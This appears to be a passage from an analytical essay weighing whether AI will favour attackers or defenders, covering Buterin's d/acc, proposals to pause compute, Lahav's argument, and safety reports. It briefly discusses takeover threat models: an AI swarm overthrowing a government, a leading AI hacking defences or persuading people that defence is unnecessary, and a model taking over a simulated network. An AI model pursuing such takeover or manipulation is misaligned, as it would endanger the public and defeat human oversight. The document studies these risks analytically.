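The map's directory lists 72 projects, leaving out a few whose websites the compilers couldn't confirm. Only three work directly on infectious disease: Varro, the germicidal light project OSLUV and the pathogen database Pathoplexus. None screens DNA orders. Most of the others build for blockchains, including stablecoin issuers and bridges between networks. Gitcoin concludes that digital infrastructure is comparatively mature while physical resilience lags. That may be right, but the count is poor evidence for it, because a crypto organization probably knows of more crypto projects than other kinds. The map also doesn't measure offense, and a fair assessment of the crypto sector would count attacks on it, such as the large cryptocurrency thefts of 2025.

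Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, launched a "def/acc" cohort in London in 2024. Gitcoin cites the launch as a sign of growing institutional recognition. Investors have since put \$30 million into Valthos, \$15 million into Red Queen Bio and \$4 million into Aclid, all young biosecurity companies. These are inputs, and no funder of defensive startups appears to have published how many of its companies have a working product, how many people each product protects, or what happened in an attack. A funder could report the first two for every company it has backed, including those that failed.

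### The short-timelines objection

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from the AI safety community. These critics said his program might work if strong AI were half a century away, but human-level AI may be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They argued that society would therefore also have to slow down dangerous AI, through regulation that could upset powerful people. This objection is about whether the defenses will arrive in time, so someone can accept every item on Buterin's list and still make it.

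Adoption data partly support the objection. Coverage of internet routes recently grew about six percentage points a year. At that pace, a defense starting near zero would cover less than a fifth of its population after three years. But adoption can speed up, as it did in 2026 when coverage of Chinese routes rose suddenly.

In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts much of the criticism, concedes that he had proposed no specific way to slow dangerous AI, and offers two. The first is legal liability for the damage that AI does. He suggests that it could cover users, deployers, developers and the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. If something stronger were needed, he would support a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would need signatures from three international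 bodies every week to keep running.

Buterin calls both measures temporary because a laptop will probably be able to run in five years what takes a supercomputer today. Their value depends on what defenders do with the extra time. At the earlier global pace of six points a year, a two-year pause adds 12 points of coverage. Buterin argues that one year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The hundred is rhetorical, but China's coverage rose 77 points in about three months, which would have taken about 13 years at the earlier global pace.

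In his reply to *AI 2027*, he adds that attackers wouldn't be the only ones with advanced AI. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install filters and sensors in buildings. This depends on several conditions, most of which he states himself. Local authorities must be independent of the leading AI, which must be unable to hack their defenses and must not have persuaded people that defense is unnecessary. He writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Against persuasion, he recommends AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to them, but so far he can point only to scattered pilots, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages. His conditions also don't cover the possibility that an AI much more capable than its opponents could attack in a way nobody has thought of, so defenses against known weapons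 provide limited reassurance.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks AI development should probably slow down now. His warning is a forecast about AI models rather than the criminals behind most cyber statistics, so a fall in fraud losses would be little evidence against it.

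### Offense first, defense later

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, chief executive of the security firm Irregular, accepts that AI might eventually check every line of code and patch flaws before attackers can use them. He objects to treating the next few years as though they will resemble that future. He says AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. Irregular's summary of the essay gives no figures for this claim.

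Whether Lahav is right depends on the measure. From May 22 to November 2, 2026, the number of patched flaws from Anthropic's open-source program grew 6.5-fold, while a cyber time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would grow about 2.2-fold. That seems to contradict Lahav, although the first figure is for a count of patches that began at 97 and the second is for the length of tasks a model can complete. The number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not patched is more relevant to users, and it tripled. This supports Lahav for open-source software, but it doesn't show what happened at companies that repair their own code, where the number of fixes has grown much faster.

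Buterin and Lahav disagree less than their titles suggest. Buterin also expects attackers to find many bugs in the short term if they alone have a very capable bug finder, and he is optimistic about what he calls the endgame. The National Academies likewise expect AI to help attackers in the near term by shortening key stages of their operations, and see long-term potential for defenders.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative article is more skeptical about offense, arguing that AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective and that defense probably has more to gain from automation. GPT-6 Astra's takeover of a hardened simulated network suggests that attacks are also becoming more effective, at least at breaking in. But the article is mainly about whether states can use cyberattacks to gain a strategic advantage, which a simulated break-in does little to test.

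### Who gets the defenses first

Another criticism, similar to Murphy and Stone's, is that AI may protect well-resourced organizations first. *Monday AI Radar 21*, a commentary on AI news, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a head start for key companies and calls it the best path forward. That view is reasonable because releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone would also have given it to attackers. Small firms that use those companies' software may also benefit once they install the fixes.

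Whether defense has advanced can depend on how an analyst weights the organizations. Suppose that 100 large companies hold 80% of a country's personal records and 900 small ones hold the rest. In one year, a large company's chance of a break-in falls from 20% to 10%, while a small company's chance rises from 5% to 8%.

| Average chance of a break-in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each company once | 6.5% | 8.2% |
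| Weighting companies by the records they hold | 17% | 9.6% |

Records have become safer even though most companies have become less safe. More data wouldn't settle a disagreement between someone who cares about the records and someone who runs a small company. The available history is closer to what critics fear, because small businesses have fared much worse than the largest companies in Cyentia's data, though this mostly happened before current AI models.

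### The claim that the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the balance between attack and defense much, because earlier technologies didn't. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor become dominant. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the online economy. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people killed in wars shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An army must hold the land it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own information.

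However, war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense. Easy attack should make wars more frequent, while easy defense can make them last longer, as in the First World War, so deaths can stay level while the balance moves. Castles, cannons and machine guns all changed how easily armies could take ground. Even a brief offensive advantage can permanently destroy a society. Tabarrok's explanation also doesn't fit a lone attacker with a virus, who has no territory to hold, or an AI system that doesn't need breathable air.

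His other data are weaker than they look. Growth of 4% a year for 40 years multiplies a budget almost fivefold, so even if harm stayed level, defenders paid more to keep it there. Twenty years without a deliberate pandemic would rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about 15% a year. In cybersecurity, Lawfare cites an estimate that computer worms, which exploited Microsoft's insecure software, caused more than \$250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004. Worm losses have not continued on that scale, which suggests that the balance for this kind of attack shifted a great deal within a few years.

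*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* later made a similar argument that is harder to dismiss. If \$10,000 worth of drones can destroy a \$10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers it would otherwise lose, so the price of the carriers is an upper limit on the harm. One reply is that this works when the balance changes slowly compared with how fast defenders adapt, but can fail when it changes quickly.

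That condition can be measured, at least roughly. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it more than triples in 243 days, the median repair time Veracode reports. This doesn't show that defenders will be overwhelmed, because they can do other things besides fixing flaws. But if repair time fell faster than the doubling time, Tabarrok's position would look much stronger.

### The International AI Safety Report's judgment

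The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a broader expert review of the evidence, said in an October 2025 update that it was unclear how the balance in cybersecurity would evolve. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, whereas a defender has to find and patch them all, but AI also lets defenders fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The update cites a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. This prediction is about attackers' abilities, so it could come true even if AI helps defenders more.

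The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached the same judgment in February, before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so its judgment does not cover either model. Its evidence on resilience includes a survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how well prepared they think their countries are for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures confidence, which could change even if protection does not.

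The research group BISI, in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says offensive capability is currently growing faster than defensive capability. It notes that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The rise is real, but showing that offense is growing faster requires equally good data on defense, which scores on hacking tasks don't provide. Lohn declined to predict which side AI will favor in cybersecurity and instead set out arguments in both directions.

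### Where people disagree, and what nobody tracks

Better measurements would settle only some of these disputes.

| Question | Source of the disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers gain more from AI than defenders today? | Facts | Repeated measurements of how exposed the same systems are |
| Will AI make software very hard to attack? | Mostly time span, since Lahav and Buterin both expect danger before any lasting defensive advantage | Forecasts with dates |
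| Does the history of war apply to AI? | The threat, since states have to defend themselves but some attackers don't | A separate assessment for each kind of attacker |
| Is defense advancing if only large companies become safer? | The definition of progress | Results by size of organization |

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* argues against relying on defensive acceleration (d/acc), but calls some of it "very promising", particularly in biotechnology.

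None of these assessments systematically compares AI's offensive capability with the coverage of defenses for the same targets. Healey and Jain's cyber indicators and the 100 Days Mission scorecard come closer to a regular record, but each covers one field and neither measures what AI adds to attacks. In October 2025, the policy blog CWPS (2025) called for an "Offense–Defense Cost Index", a continuously updated comparison of offensive and defensive performance worldwide, supported by mandatory reporting on AI and drone capabilities. Such an index would have the same problems with scales and weights as any other composite. The reporting requirement is more useful because analysts could use the data for separate comparisons even without the index.
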